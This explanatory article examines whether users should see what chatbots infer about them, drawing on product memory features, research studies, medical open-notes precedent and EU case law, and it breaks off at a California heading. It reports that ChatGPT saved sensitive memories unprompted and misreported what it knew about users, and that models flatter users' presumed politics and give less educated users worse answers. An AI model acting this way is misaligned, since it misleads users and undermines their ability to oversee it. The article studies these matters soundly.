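# Should people see what AI systems infer about them?

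## What AI systems infer about people and how much of it people can see

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude draw conclusions about the people who use them. Someone who asks about mortgage rates reveals something about their income, and someone who asks about a drug's side effects reveals something about their health. The system may adjust its answers to fit. Users never see most of these conclusions. The system saves a few in short notes that it consults again weeks later, while others exist only for the seconds it takes to compute a reply. People disagree about whether users should be able to see these conclusions, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the conclusions are, where they are held and how much of them companies already show.

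This section uses four terms, several of which have other meanings in engineering. An *observation* is a fact about a person that comes directly from what they said or did. An *inference* is a conclusion about a person that goes beyond what they stated. Engineers also use "inference" to mean running a trained model, but this section does not. *Stored memory* is text about a user that an AI system saves and uses again in later conversations. The *user model* is everything a system holds or computes about a user that shapes its answers, whether or not it is written down in words.

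### From a message to a conclusion

A woman asks a chatbot to help her edit a sick-leave note to her manager. She mentions that she woke up with a fever again and can send the client handoff tonight. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind these chatbots, forms a view of someone's life from a request for help with wording. The paper's software, the Reflective Layer, does this in two steps.

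Turning a message into observations takes little interpretation. The software writes a short record for each fact and links it to the original message: the user wants help with a sick-leave note, she says she can send the handoff tonight, she woke up with a fever again. Little here would surprise her, although the title of the last record, "Recurring Fever", goes slightly beyond what she said. The line between observation and inference is less clear in practice than in the definitions.

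To move from observation to inference, the model reads these records together with related earlier ones and writes hypotheses about her. It may suggest that she feels pressure to work while sick, or that she has an ongoing health problem, though she said neither. Her message by itself carries little information about her long-term health, so the model relies on general knowledge of workplaces, illness and how employees write to managers. Its conclusions can therefore be wrong in ways that observations rarely are. She may have a toddler who brings viruses home from nursery, or she may like this client and want to finish the job.

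The software gives its conclusion about work pressure two scores. It rates its confidence at 78%, which is its own estimate, not a measure of how often such guesses are right. It rates the conclusion's sensitivity at 84% because health and workplace stress emerged from a practical writing request. The sensitivity score is based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on what the information is, who receives it, and the norms of the setting in which the person gave it. Monteiro and colleagues use the score to decide which inferences to show people first, not to settle what is private.

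They then ran the same procedure on the exported ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, who on the whole reacted with more curiosity than distress. These users saw inferences that a language model can draw from their chats, which are a different set from the conclusions ChatGPT itself had drawn and was acting on. Those conclusions are much harder to access.

### Where an inference can sit

If the chatbot concludes that the woman feels pressure to work while ill, what she could do about that conclusion depends on where it ends up.

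The system may save an inference as a line of text in a list, such as "feels pressure to work when sick". The user can open, correct or delete that line. This is the most visible form an inference takes, and most of the public argument about chatbot memory is about it.

An inference about a user may also go into a summary that the system writes for its own use. Software condenses past conversations in the background and gives the result to the model when a new conversation starts, before the user's question. The user may be able to see all of this summary, a tidied version of it, or none of it. The raw version can look odd to an outsider. *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, cites a 2025 blog post about the information ChatGPT was collecting on some paying subscribers, which included a guess at the user's country and a tally of how many messages showed "good interaction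 quality". Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which can include remarks about the user.

An AI system may also infer something about a person without ever putting it into words. A language model turns each word or word fragment of a conversation into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer adjusts the numbers based on the surrounding text, and the last one produces a probability for every possible next word. In the process, the numbers come to encode a good deal about the text, including what sort of person probably wrote it. If the pattern typical of anxious, unwell employees is strong, the model may write a more apologetic draft or end its reply by suggesting a doctor, without any sentence stating that the user is anxious or unwell.

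Researchers can detect some of these inferences with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train to predict one attribute, such as the writer's age or education, from the model's internal numbers alone. A probe misses any attribute that its makers didn't train it to predict, and it makes mistakes of its own. A company that displayed probe readings to its users would therefore show them only an approximation of what the model infers.

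Deleting a saved line therefore does less than it seems to. If the woman removes "feels pressure to work when sick" from the list, the model can still infer much the same thing the next time she mentions a fever and a deadline in one message.

### What the main chatbots show in late 2026

ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI all give users some control over the details these assistants remember. The companies differ in how they display those details and how complete the display is.

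OpenAI and Anthropic have recently changed their chatbots' memory in opposite directions. ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of separate saved items, and OpenAI later added a process called "dreaming". According to Thurrott, the version that began reaching paying users in the United States in June 2026 curates memories from the chat history in the background and produces a summary that users can open and steer. Claude used to write a synthesis of past chats, updated every 24 hours. It now saves individual topics during the conversation, and users can read, edit or delete each one. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reported this change on 25 August.

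In October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* said that the memory summary does not include everything ChatGPT remembers. The summary may leave out details that are less relevant, that are "unsuitable for the summary", or that come from sources ChatGPT does not display individually. A feature called Sources, which can appear under an answer, lists past chats, files or emails that contributed to it, but the list may not show every factor. Even when memory is off, OpenAI may use personal context for limited safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations.

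Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* tells users that they can see "exactly what Claude remembers" and that everything is listed by topic. The list covers stored memory but not what the model infers about a user within a conversation and does not save, so even a complete list shows only part of the user model.

Google gives users a partial view of what Gemini infers about them. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying privacy pages explain that users can view, edit and delete a memory summary of what Gemini "understands about you". The data Google collects as people use Gemini includes "chat summaries and personalised insights", and Gemini generates those insights from past chats when memory is on. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google's announcement of a feature that links Gemini to a user's other Google apps, warns of "over-personalization",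 meaning that the model may draw mistaken connections about the user.

Microsoft uses the word "infer" most directly, saying that what Copilot "infers from your chats becomes memories" that a user with a work account can manage. Meta tailors its assistant's answers using remembered details, the age and gender in the user's profile, and interests it derives from activity across its products, including which advertisements the person looks at. Deleting what Meta AI remembers from a chat would still leave a user model built on the profile data and derived interests.

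The outcome for the woman with the sick-leave note would therefore depend on the product. Claude's default settings should keep her possible health problem out of memory, because Anthropic stores health and other sensitive subjects only if the user opts in. Claude shows a notice the first time it declines to save such an item. It never saves some things, such as criminal history and immigration status, even on request. Gemini may use sensitive information that she shared in her chats to personalise later answers. OpenAI tells users that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it. These rules govern what a model keeps, and none of them stops it from making the inference during the conversation.

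If she wrote the note on a company Copilot account, her employer's administrators could use Microsoft's tools for legal searches and data requests to search and export both her saved memories and those Copilot inferred from her chat history. Her employer could then see the inference that she feels pressure to work while ill, and may itself be the source of that pressure. On personal accounts, Microsoft says personalised advertisements in Copilot might draw on saved memories and chat history, though users can switch this off. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements.

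Chatbot settings don't always let people fully correct or remove what the system remembers. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a memory can remain after a user deletes the conversation it came from. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a detail but doesn't remove its source. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes July 2025 tests by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, in which chatbots sometimes deleted memories on request and sometimes brought deleted ones back. Those tests predate the current designs of ChatGPT and Claude.

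Users can also ask a chatbot what it knows about them, as OpenAI and Google both suggest. Google's suggested wording is "What do you know about me?" Wang and colleagues tested a simple version of this in April and May 2025 by having participants ask their own chatbots whether they knew the participant's name. Among ChatGPT users who had entered a name in the product's settings, 39% were told that it did not know. Among those who had not entered one there, 24% were given a name anyway, and it was wrong in 15 of those 36 cases. ChatGPT was running a small model, GPT-4o mini, in that test, and later models may do better. Still, a name is about the easiest thing to get right, and a chatbot that misreports whether it has one is a poor source on whether it has inferred that someone is ill.

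Wang and colleagues also found that when participants asked for dating apps, ChatGPT recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, two of whom identified as queer men. The app may have been filler in a list of five, or something in those accounts may have led the model to guess the users' sexual orientation. Neither the researchers nor the people who received the recommendation could tell which, and no display would have cleared this up.

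### What ChatGPT saved, and who knew about it

The best evidence of what ChatGPT has actually saved about people, beyond the intended behavior described in its help pages, comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them for research. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, with 2,050 entries in total, and the researchers traced each entry back to the message that triggered it.

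Only 84 of those messages, or 4%, contained a request to remember something. In the other 96%, ChatGPT saved a memory without being asked. Dash and colleagues counted requests by searching for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", so they would have missed users who asked in some other way, or perhaps in another language. The true share of unrequested memories may be a little lower, but it would take a great many missed requests to change the overall finding.

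About 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, a broad class that includes even names. Columbia Journalism Review's article misreported this as the share containing sensitive personal data. The law's narrower class of specially protected data, which includes health, sexual orientation and political opinion, accounted for 7% of entries (151 of them), and 61% of those concerned health. Still, 35 of the 65 users with memories had at least one such entry. According to OpenAI's documentation at the time, the company had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unprompted. All these shares are approximate because a language model classified the entries, and it agreed with the human annotators 73% of the time on a sample of 100.

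Dash and colleagues also found entries about a user's state of mind in 52% of memories, most of them recording a desire. Their example is a note that a user fears failure, particularly over big career decisions. A reader of the list cannot tell whether such an entry repeats what the user said or interprets it. The researchers judged 84% of all entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said, so stored memory is mostly observation with some inference mixed in.

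These entries come from ChatGPT's older list of separate items. ChatGPT updates the newer summary from the chat history by itself, so it normally saves things there without being asked.

Users could open that older list at any time, but many did not know it existed. In a study by Wang and colleagues, 68% of ChatGPT users had not known about these "memory banks". Among those whose banks already contained something, the share was 55%. The participants were active users whom the researchers recruited online in the United States, in equal numbers of Black and White women and men, so they do not mirror the population. Awareness has also probably grown since the spring of 2025, as the companies have made memory more prominent. Still, only some people will see what a system has stored about them if they have to look for it in a settings menu.

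### The precedent in medicine

The closest large-scale precedent is *open notes*, the practice of letting patients read their clinicians' written notes online. In 2010, 105 primary care doctors at three American health systems, in Boston, Pennsylvania and Seattle, began a year-long pilot in which their patients could read visit notes online. All three systems kept the notes open afterward. Other American hospitals followed during the next decade, Sweden started putting records online in 2012, and since 2021 federal rules have required most American providers to give patients electronic access to their notes. Like the text that a chatbot keeps about its user, a clinician's note mixes observations, such as a temperature or a reported symptom, with inferences, such as a suspicion that the patient drinks more than he admits. A doctor who saw the woman with the fever might well put both of the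 chatbot's conclusions in her chart. Clinicians wrote their notes for professional use, and for a long time patients seldom read them. As the notes opened up, researchers questioned patients and doctors, and in some places ran trials, so medicine has more than a decade of evidence on what people do when they can read what someone else has concluded about them.

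## The main positions and the questions that divide them

Some people think anyone described in a record should routinely be able to read it. Others agree but want exceptions and delays where reading could do harm. Critics of both positions would keep the working record private and have auditors check it. Many privacy scholars care less about who sees an inference than about who may draw it and what they may do with it. The case for showing records comes mostly from medicine, while the cases for auditing and for limits on drawing and using inferences come from philosophy and privacy research, so all of them need some adapting before they apply to chatbots.

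### Show inferences by default

*Patients, clinicians and open notes* (Blease, Salmi and colleagues, 2021) makes the most developed argument for access by default. It draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of *epistemic injustice*, a wrong done to someone as a knower. Fricker describes *testimonial injustice*, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credence because of a prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is, and *hermeneutical injustice*, in which people cannot make sense of their own experience, or get others to see it, because they lack the means to interpret it. Her example of the second is sexual harassment, which women struggled to make others recognise before the concept existed.

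Clinicians who oppose open notes mostly predict that the notes will confuse or frighten patients, who will then take up staff time with questions. In Uppsala, the first Swedish region to open its records, clinicians' complaints on this ground reached nine authorities. Yet in surveys of patients who have read their notes, few report confusion or worry. Blease and colleagues conclude that the prediction rests on a stereotype of ill people as fragile or incompetent, and that withholding notes for that reason is testimonial injustice. It also leads to hermeneutical injustice, because patients without their notes lose a means of understanding their illness, and their doctors lose the reader best placed to notice certain mistakes.

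The weakest step is inferring prejudice from a wrong prediction. A doctor can overestimate how many patients will panic simply because the few who do are the ones who telephone. *Sharing Clinical Notes in Psychotherapy* avoids this step. It argues that therapists owe patients an account of the treatment and its alternatives, that a session leaves little time for this, and that notes patients can read at home would help to provide it. This argument holds whatever clinicians think of their patients, but sharing notes does little good when they are only a line or two long.

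Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, think psychiatry would do better without Fricker's concept of epistemic injustice. They argue that ordinary standards of good practice already condemn the cases its supporters cite, and that a psychiatric diagnosis, unlike race or gender, sometimes does bear on how reliable a person's account is. They describe a depressed man in an emergency room who denies any recent suicide attempt, although his blood contains a nearly toxic level of a common painkiller and marks on his neck suggest a hanging, so good care means doubting him. Kidd, Spencer and Harris (2023), in *Epistemic Injustice Should Matter to Psychiatrists*, defend the concept. Kidd replies on the blog of the Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare Project (2023) that patients still report that clinicians do not listen, even though those standards have long been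 in place. Little of this dispute bears on access to notes, because a doctor can doubt what the man says and still let him read that she doubts it.

Researchers who build displays of a chatbot's user model also want people to see it, though they do not argue from injustice. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, note that chatbots fit their answers to the user, sometimes in ways that harm the user. A model may tell people what their politics suggest they want to hear, or give worse answers to people who seem less educated. The user sees only the answer and has nothing to compare it with. Asking the chatbot to explain itself does not help, because language models produce convincing but unreliable explanations of their outputs. Chen and colleagues therefore put probe readings of the user's age, gender, education and social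 class beside the conversation, with controls for changing them. One person who tried it said that if the user model was always there, "I'd rather see it and be able to ...".

Probes are only approximate, but Chen and colleagues compare them to early car fuel gauges, which swung wildly with the car's motion and still told drivers whether they had any fuel. The comparison works if users know the gauge is rough, but they may not. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) cites research in which even unfaithful explanations increased people's trust in AI. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people who saw a display of a model's internals trusted the system more but didn't feel any better able to predict it. *Neural Transparency* argues that such displays support informed consent regardless of how much control they give users, but people can't give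 informed consent based on a wrong reading.

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a tool called Latent Mirror that would let users test whether an AI's inferences about them affect its answers. A user who thought a chatbot had inferred she was anxious could suppress that part of its user model and compare its advice before and after. If the advice stayed the same, the inference probably had little effect on it.

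### Show them, with exceptions and delays

Many mental health clinicians accept that patients should read most of their clinical notes but want to withhold some. Denneson, Cromer and colleagues (2017), in *A Qualitative Analysis of How Online Access to Mental Health Notes*, interviewed 28 clinicians and nurses at the US Veterans Health Administration, where patients can read every progress note online and staff cannot hide any. Those who were worried argued that treatment depends on trust, which builds slowly, and that patients often drop out and come back several times before they feel safe enough to accept help. Notes contain impressions that the clinician has not voiced, and a patient who reads them alone at home, without the clinician's tone or explanation, may never return. The clinician then feels responsible for what happens to the patient.

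One patient came in angry that his notes mentioned his haircut. The clinician had recorded it because clinicians routinely consider grooming when judging how depressed someone is. The remark was an observation, so he would still have seen it under a rule that hid only inferences. Other interviewees welcomed open notes. One had heard from patients that the notes showed how much work and care had gone into their treatment.

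In *Preparing Patients and Clinicians for Open Notes in Mental Health*, Blease, Torous and colleagues (2021) asked 70 experts with experience of open notes what rules should govern patients' access to their notes. The experts came from six countries, and most were practising clinicians. Some wanted a delay of at least a week. One pointed to Estonia, where a doctor may close data to the patient for up to six months and must then disclose it. Others would let clinicians decide case by case.

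It is hard to decide where the exceptions should stop. The conditions that respondents suggested for exemption included schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, personality disorders and substance abuse, which cover a large part of psychiatry. Dissenters answered that "open notes means open notes" and that a diagnosis alone never justifies a restriction. *Psychiatrists’ perceptions of conditions and consequences* cites a survey of international experts who judged that blocking access does more harm than good, partly because patients feel stigmatised by it. Supporters of exceptions in the panel replied by proposing that the clinician record a reason and a review date, that two clinicians sign, and that a panel including paid service users audit how many records stayed closed past their review date.

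Those safeguards would make it harder for clinicians to withhold notes out of habit. Chatbots have exceptions without these safeguards. For example, OpenAI can leave details out of its memory summary without giving the user a reason or a date. A company could log each omission and its reason for an outside reviewer, but users would then be relying on someone they never meet.

### Keep the working record private and audit it

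The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, a BBC series, that transparency can reduce honesty, because people who expect the public to read everything they write learn to write evasively. Nguyen develops this argument in *Transparency is Surveillance*. Experts often act on reasons that outsiders cannot follow. If they must justify themselves to outsiders, they may act as before and invent reasons for show, which is O'Neill's worry. Or they may stop doing anything they cannot explain simply, which deprives the public of their expertise. Nguyen's example is Charity Navigator, an American watchdog that for years rated charities chiefly on how little they spent on overhead. Donors could understand that figure, but charities cut staff they needed in order to lower it.

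Doctors could go wrong in both ways. A doctor might write a bland note and go on suspecting a drinking problem, or drop the suspicion because she would not want to write it down. Blease and colleagues quote a British GP who, in a 2020 article, expected to leave out mismatches between symptoms and signs, worries about self-care, and unlikely diagnoses worth checking. *Psychiatrists' perceptions of conditions and consequences* describes psychiatrists' similar need to write down early hypotheses for themselves or colleagues before raising them with the patient.

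Nguyen's target, however, is oversight of experts by the general public, usually through simplified metrics. Nguyen does not discuss patients who read their own files, and a patient, unlike the public, knows more than anyone about the person the record describes. *Glass Hospitals* makes a related argument about medicine, that trust in health experts need not rest on transparency and that discretion has a place in a healthy relationship of trust.

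Supporters of a private record still need someone to check it, and they disagree about who that should be. Nguyen would choose fellow experts because they are least likely to misunderstand it, but concedes that the public has less reason to trust overseers the closer they are to the people they oversee. Zeynep Pamuk of the University of Oxford, who writes about the algorithms that governments use to make decisions, argues that giving individuals explanations leaves them dependent on experts. Pamuk wants the public to have information it can understand about how a whole system distributes benefits and burdens, which is close to the kind of oversight that Nguyen fears most.

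Auditors of either sort will miss some errors. If a chatbot concludes that the woman with the sick-leave note has an ongoing health problem, an auditor won't know that she catches viruses from her toddler. But auditors will catch some errors that she cannot, such as worse answers for less educated users, which show up only across many conversations. Letting people see a record may improve it as well as make it less candid. *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* (Meier-Diedrich, Blease and colleagues, 2025) found less demeaning language after three German clinics opened their notes to patients, and the clinicians felt that the information they recorded had mostly stayed the same.

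### Limit what may be inferred or used

The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum developed *contextual integrity*, the basis of the sensitivity score mentioned earlier. It defines privacy as information moving according to the norms of the setting where a person shared it, so a person can lose privacy even if no secret is revealed. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) lists the parts of an information flow: the type of information, the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, and the *transmission principle*, or the terms on which the information moves.

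When the woman tells her manager that she has a fever, she is both the sender and the subject, the manager is the recipient, and the information is about her health. The transmission principle is roughly that an employee explains an absence to someone who will use the explanation to handle that absence. If the manager passes the information to a life insurer, the recipient and the terms both change. On this view, that flow is wrong even if the information is true, and copying her in does not make it acceptable.

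Bogen, in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, applies the same worry to chatbots. People use one assistant to draft work emails, interpret blood tests and plan budgets, and she asks what would stop it from drawing on all of this when someone wants career advice, or when the person's AI agent negotiates with a life insurer. Companies have strong reasons to allow this, because language models are much alike and stored personal details help them keep customers and sell advertising. In one benchmark cited in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), leading models revealed personal details where they did not belong at rates of up to 69%.

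Inference makes the problem worse because it produces information that nobody sent. A participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues had brainstormed ideas for a course on acting for business and found that the software had inferred an interest in acting. People write a prompt for a particular situation, but an inference drawn from it can be used in any other. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) therefore holds that any assessment of privacy harm must include whether information was later moved, used or reasoned from across settings, not just how it was collected.

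Critics of personalised AI add that showing someone their profile doesn't reduce the company's power over it. The programmer Simon Willison used a specially worded prompt to get the long summary that ChatGPT had built of him, and the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted it. Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* calls the prospect of such profiling "intimate surveillance". Willison could read the summary, but the company still held it.

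Forbidding language models to make inferences about users is hard, because a model that could not guess at a user's health would answer medical questions badly. Monteiro and colleagues argue that asking people to share less doesn't solve the problem either, since users cannot foresee what a model will conclude from what they still share. They propose controls at three later points. Users could accept or reject an inference when the system draws it, correct it, restrict it or let it expire while the system keeps it, and approve each outside recipient before the system shares it. They concede that approving everything may be too much work. Their scheme also depends on showing people the inferences, since users cannot restrict what they have never seen. Those who distrust such displays would have to let a regulator set the limits instead, and the regulator would first have to decide which norms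 apply to a tool that people treat as a secretary, a doctor and a friend at different times.

### When someone else may read the screen

Suppose a woman shares a tablet and a chatbot account with her husband. Over a month she asks how to open a bank account in her own name, how long a cracked rib takes to heal, and which hostels accept children. The system infers that her husband is hurting her, though she has never said so.

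This problem has already arisen with online medical records. One English GP surveyed for *Patient Online Record Access in English Primary Care* recalled that a patient's partner had got into her record and found her disclosure of domestic violence. It is unclear how common this is. Staff interviewed for *Primary care staff’s views and experience of patients’ online access* feared that abusers would force patients to share their records, but had not seen this happen.

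In such cases, Blease and colleagues think it right to block access temporarily when a patient tells her clinician that she would be at greater risk if a controlling partner read the notes. This exception depends on the patient speaking up, but the woman with the tablet has told no one. If the system displayed the inference by default, her husband could find it, and if it asked her about the inference first, he could find the question on the same screen.

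Withholding the inference works better, but a week's delay does little against a man who will still be there when it ends. Hiding the text may not be enough either. One expert surveyed by Blease, Torous and colleagues noted that if a relative forces a patient to log in, just seeing that there are mental health entries may suggest that the patient has been "gossiping". A safe exception would have to leave no visible gap, and a company that makes such exceptions cannot also promise users a complete list, which Anthropic promises for Claude's stored memory.

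A private record keeps the inference from the husband unless he gets access to it some other way. But the woman can't see it either, and an auditor who samples logs months later would be too late to help her that night. OpenAI already does something partly like this when it occasionally uses personal context for safety while memory is off. Doctors disagree about how much say patients should have over what is recorded. In *Juggling confidentiality and safety*, a study of how general practices document domestic violence, one GP would leave the abuse out of the record if the woman objected and no children were at risk, while another would record it regardless because the record belongs to the health service.

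People who favour limits could let the system use the inference within the conversation, perhaps by mentioning a helpline, and then discard it. This leaves the least for the husband to find, although the chat itself stays on the tablet unless she deletes it. The system would also lose the pattern across conversations, and a question about a cracked rib means little without the ones about hostels and bank accounts.

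If a system infers that a user is suicidal, the main worry is usually about the user reading that inference. Some of the surveyed experts would withhold notes from patients with active suicidal thoughts. The German study by Meier-Diedrich and colleagues excluded suicidal patients, so its encouraging results do not cover them. Another danger is that the man in the emergency room could delete a true inference if he were allowed to edit the record as well as read it. A system could let him read the inference and add his objection without letting him erase it.

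Showing an inference helps most when a relative is deceiving the user. If an older man's nephew keeps asking him for money transfers, the man needs to know that the requests look like fraud, because otherwise he has only the nephew's account. But the nephew may have set up the phone and may be able to see the inference too. He may also be honest, in which case showing it accuses him on thin evidence. The right choice depends on the harm and on who is reading, and a chatbot usually cannot tell who is holding the device.

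### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the argument depends on facts, but evidence cannot settle all of it. Someone who thinks people have a right to know what others conclude about them will not abandon that view because an AI's notes prove dull or upsetting.

The case for default access depends on readers finding mistakes and getting them fixed. In Sweden, clinicians have no obligation to read the comments that patients leave on their notes. If nobody acts on corrections, access does much less to improve the record, and the case for relying on auditors becomes stronger. However, audits cannot make up for keeping the record private if readers catch errors that nobody else could.

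Clinicians who want exceptions expect some readers to lose trust or come to harm, and the effects may differ between most patients and the few they have in mind. For chatbots, more trust could be bad if the display is wrong.

O'Neill's and Nguyen's argument requires that writers hold back when they expect the people they describe to read their words. This loses useful information if a doctor leaves out a suspicion of cancer, but not if the doctor only leaves out an insult. Whether an AI system also writes differently for a reader is a separate question. It has no embarrassment to avoid, but its developers may train it to produce text that users like.

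Dashboards help only if the profile they display matches what drives the system's behaviour. If it does not, users will correct the profile while the user model continues to shape the answers they receive, and the case for limiting how systems use their inferences becomes much stronger.

Most of the evidence on all but the last of these points comes from clinics. A patient reads a few notes by a professional who has examined her, and she can ask that professional about them. A chatbot user would see a stream of guesses from a company that may profit from them, so findings about clinical notes may apply to only some of these questions.

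## What the law entitles people to see

People who favour access by default already have part of what they want. In the European Union and California, people can ask many companies for their personal data, and the authorities there have mostly accepted that this includes opinions and guesses about them. Most American patients can read their clinical notes online without asking for them. The rules differ in what they count as a person's data, how much an organisation has to explain, and how far people can correct what they find. Legislators wrote nearly all of these rules before chatbots kept notes on their users.

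### When an opinion about someone is their data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law since 2018, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Article 15, people can find out whether an organisation is processing their personal data and get a copy, normally within a month. Under Article 16, they can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of their own. Neither article mentions inferences, so the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has had to decide when a judgement about someone counts as their personal data.

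The CJEU first took a narrow view of what people are entitled to see. In YS and Others (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the "minute" in their files, an internal document in which an official sets out the reasons for a draft decision. The court held that the facts about an applicant in the minute, such as birth date, ethnicity and religion, were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that applicants could check facts about themselves and have them corrected, but could not do the same with a legal analysis, so showing them the analysis would serve open government and not their privacy. They had no right to the document itself either. A full summary of their data was enough, as long as they could understand it and use it to check that the data were accurate and lawfully processed.

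A Dutch court had also raised the worry that O'Neill and Nguyen share. It asked whether the state could keep minutes confidential on the ground that the minutes no longer recorded the reasons for a proposed decision once applicants had access to them. The CJEU decided the case on other grounds and did not answer that question.

Three years later the court took a broader view. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the same open-book examination four times and asked for his marked script. The accountancy institute sent him 17 documents but withheld the script, saying it contained no personal data. The CJEU held in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) that personal data includes "opinions and assessments" if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The examiner's comments met all three criteria, since they gave a view of Nowak's knowledge,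 existed to record that view and could affect his career. A chatbot's saved note that a user fears failure would seem to qualify too, because it is about her and the company keeps it to shape the answers she gets.

Both cases arose under the directive that the GDPR replaced, but the definition of personal data has barely changed. In 2014 the court reasoned that the legal analysis was not personal data partly because the applicant could not have it rectified, but in 2017 it held that what counts as personal data cannot depend on whether the person would then have rights of access and rectification. The easiest way to reconcile the rulings is that a legal analysis is mainly about the law, whereas an examiner's comment is about the candidate. On that reading, nearly everything a chatbot infers about its user is the user's personal data.

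Getting an inference corrected is harder than getting to see it. The CJEU said that Nowak could not use data protection law to improve his exam answers, because accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and wrong answers are accurate evidence of what a candidate knew. An examiner's comment would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up the scripts, or if it did not record what the examiner thought. The court did not suggest that a candidate could have a comment corrected merely because the examiner had judged badly.

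A chatbot company could use this argument to claim that "has an ongoing health problem" accurately records its model's inference, whether or not the user is ill. The user could answer that the company keeps the line to give her suitable advice, and that a false line defeats that purpose. Her argument looks stronger, since the company is not marking her. If she lost, she could still ask to add a statement under Article 16.

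### What a company has to explain

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusal of a loan. It allows them under certain conditions, for example with the person's explicit consent, and the person can then normally contest the result and ask for a human to step in. For such decisions, Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains how the EU's Court of Justice widened this category in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

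The court set out what the explanation must contain in a case about a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her, however, showed very good credit standing.

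In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision mechanism worked and of its result. A mathematical formula or a description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of her data it used and how. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

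The mismatch between the score CK received and the one that counted against her matters most for chatbots. The agency had, in effect, given her a *displayed profile*, one prepared for the person it describes to see, which differed from the profile in use. The CJEU said that if the Austrian court confirmed this, she should get the profile the agency had actually drawn up, under the ordinary right of access, along with an explanation of why the two differed. A company therefore cannot meet its duty by showing people a more flattering version of what it has inferred.

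Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU ruled out this blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. This gives the person whose data is at issue the kind of independent checker that supporters of private records want, but only after she requests an explanation and the company resists.

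### The right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law lets people check the data that go into an inference far more effectively than the inference itself. They call inferences "economy class" personal data, and they read *YS* and *Nowak* as confirming the weaker protection. In their reading, the court treated data protection law as a way to ensure that data are correct and lawfully processed, and left the quality of the reasoning to other bodies of law.

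Their remedy applies to high-risk inferences, those that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Before relying on one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and how it knows that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, the person could challenge the inference as unreasonable. For example, an insurer that inferred someone's health from their typing speed would have to justify using typing speed at all, which it would not have to do in response to a request for a copy of the data.

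The proposal is closer to the limits on inference that privacy scholars favour than to a right to see. It also addresses a problem that access alone does not solve, which is that someone who reads an inference about herself cannot judge the method behind it. It is weaker on individual mistakes. A rule that links repeated fevers to chronic illness might be statistically reliable and still be wrong about a woman whose toddler brings viruses home, so she would have to rely on the later challenge. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since filled part of the gap by requiring the company to explain its reasoning, though not to show that the reasoning was sound.

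The European Commission has proposed narrowing the right of access. Its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws published in November 2025, would let organisations refuse or charge for an access request if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Under a 2023 CJEU ruling, a patient can get a first copy of his medical records free even if he wants it as evidence against his dentist, and requests like his would be the most exposed to refusal or charges. A chatbot user who wanted to check what the company had concluded about her would still be using the right for its original purpose. The package would also redefine personal data according to whether the holder can identify the person, but a company with her account details can do so. The proposal would take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

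### California

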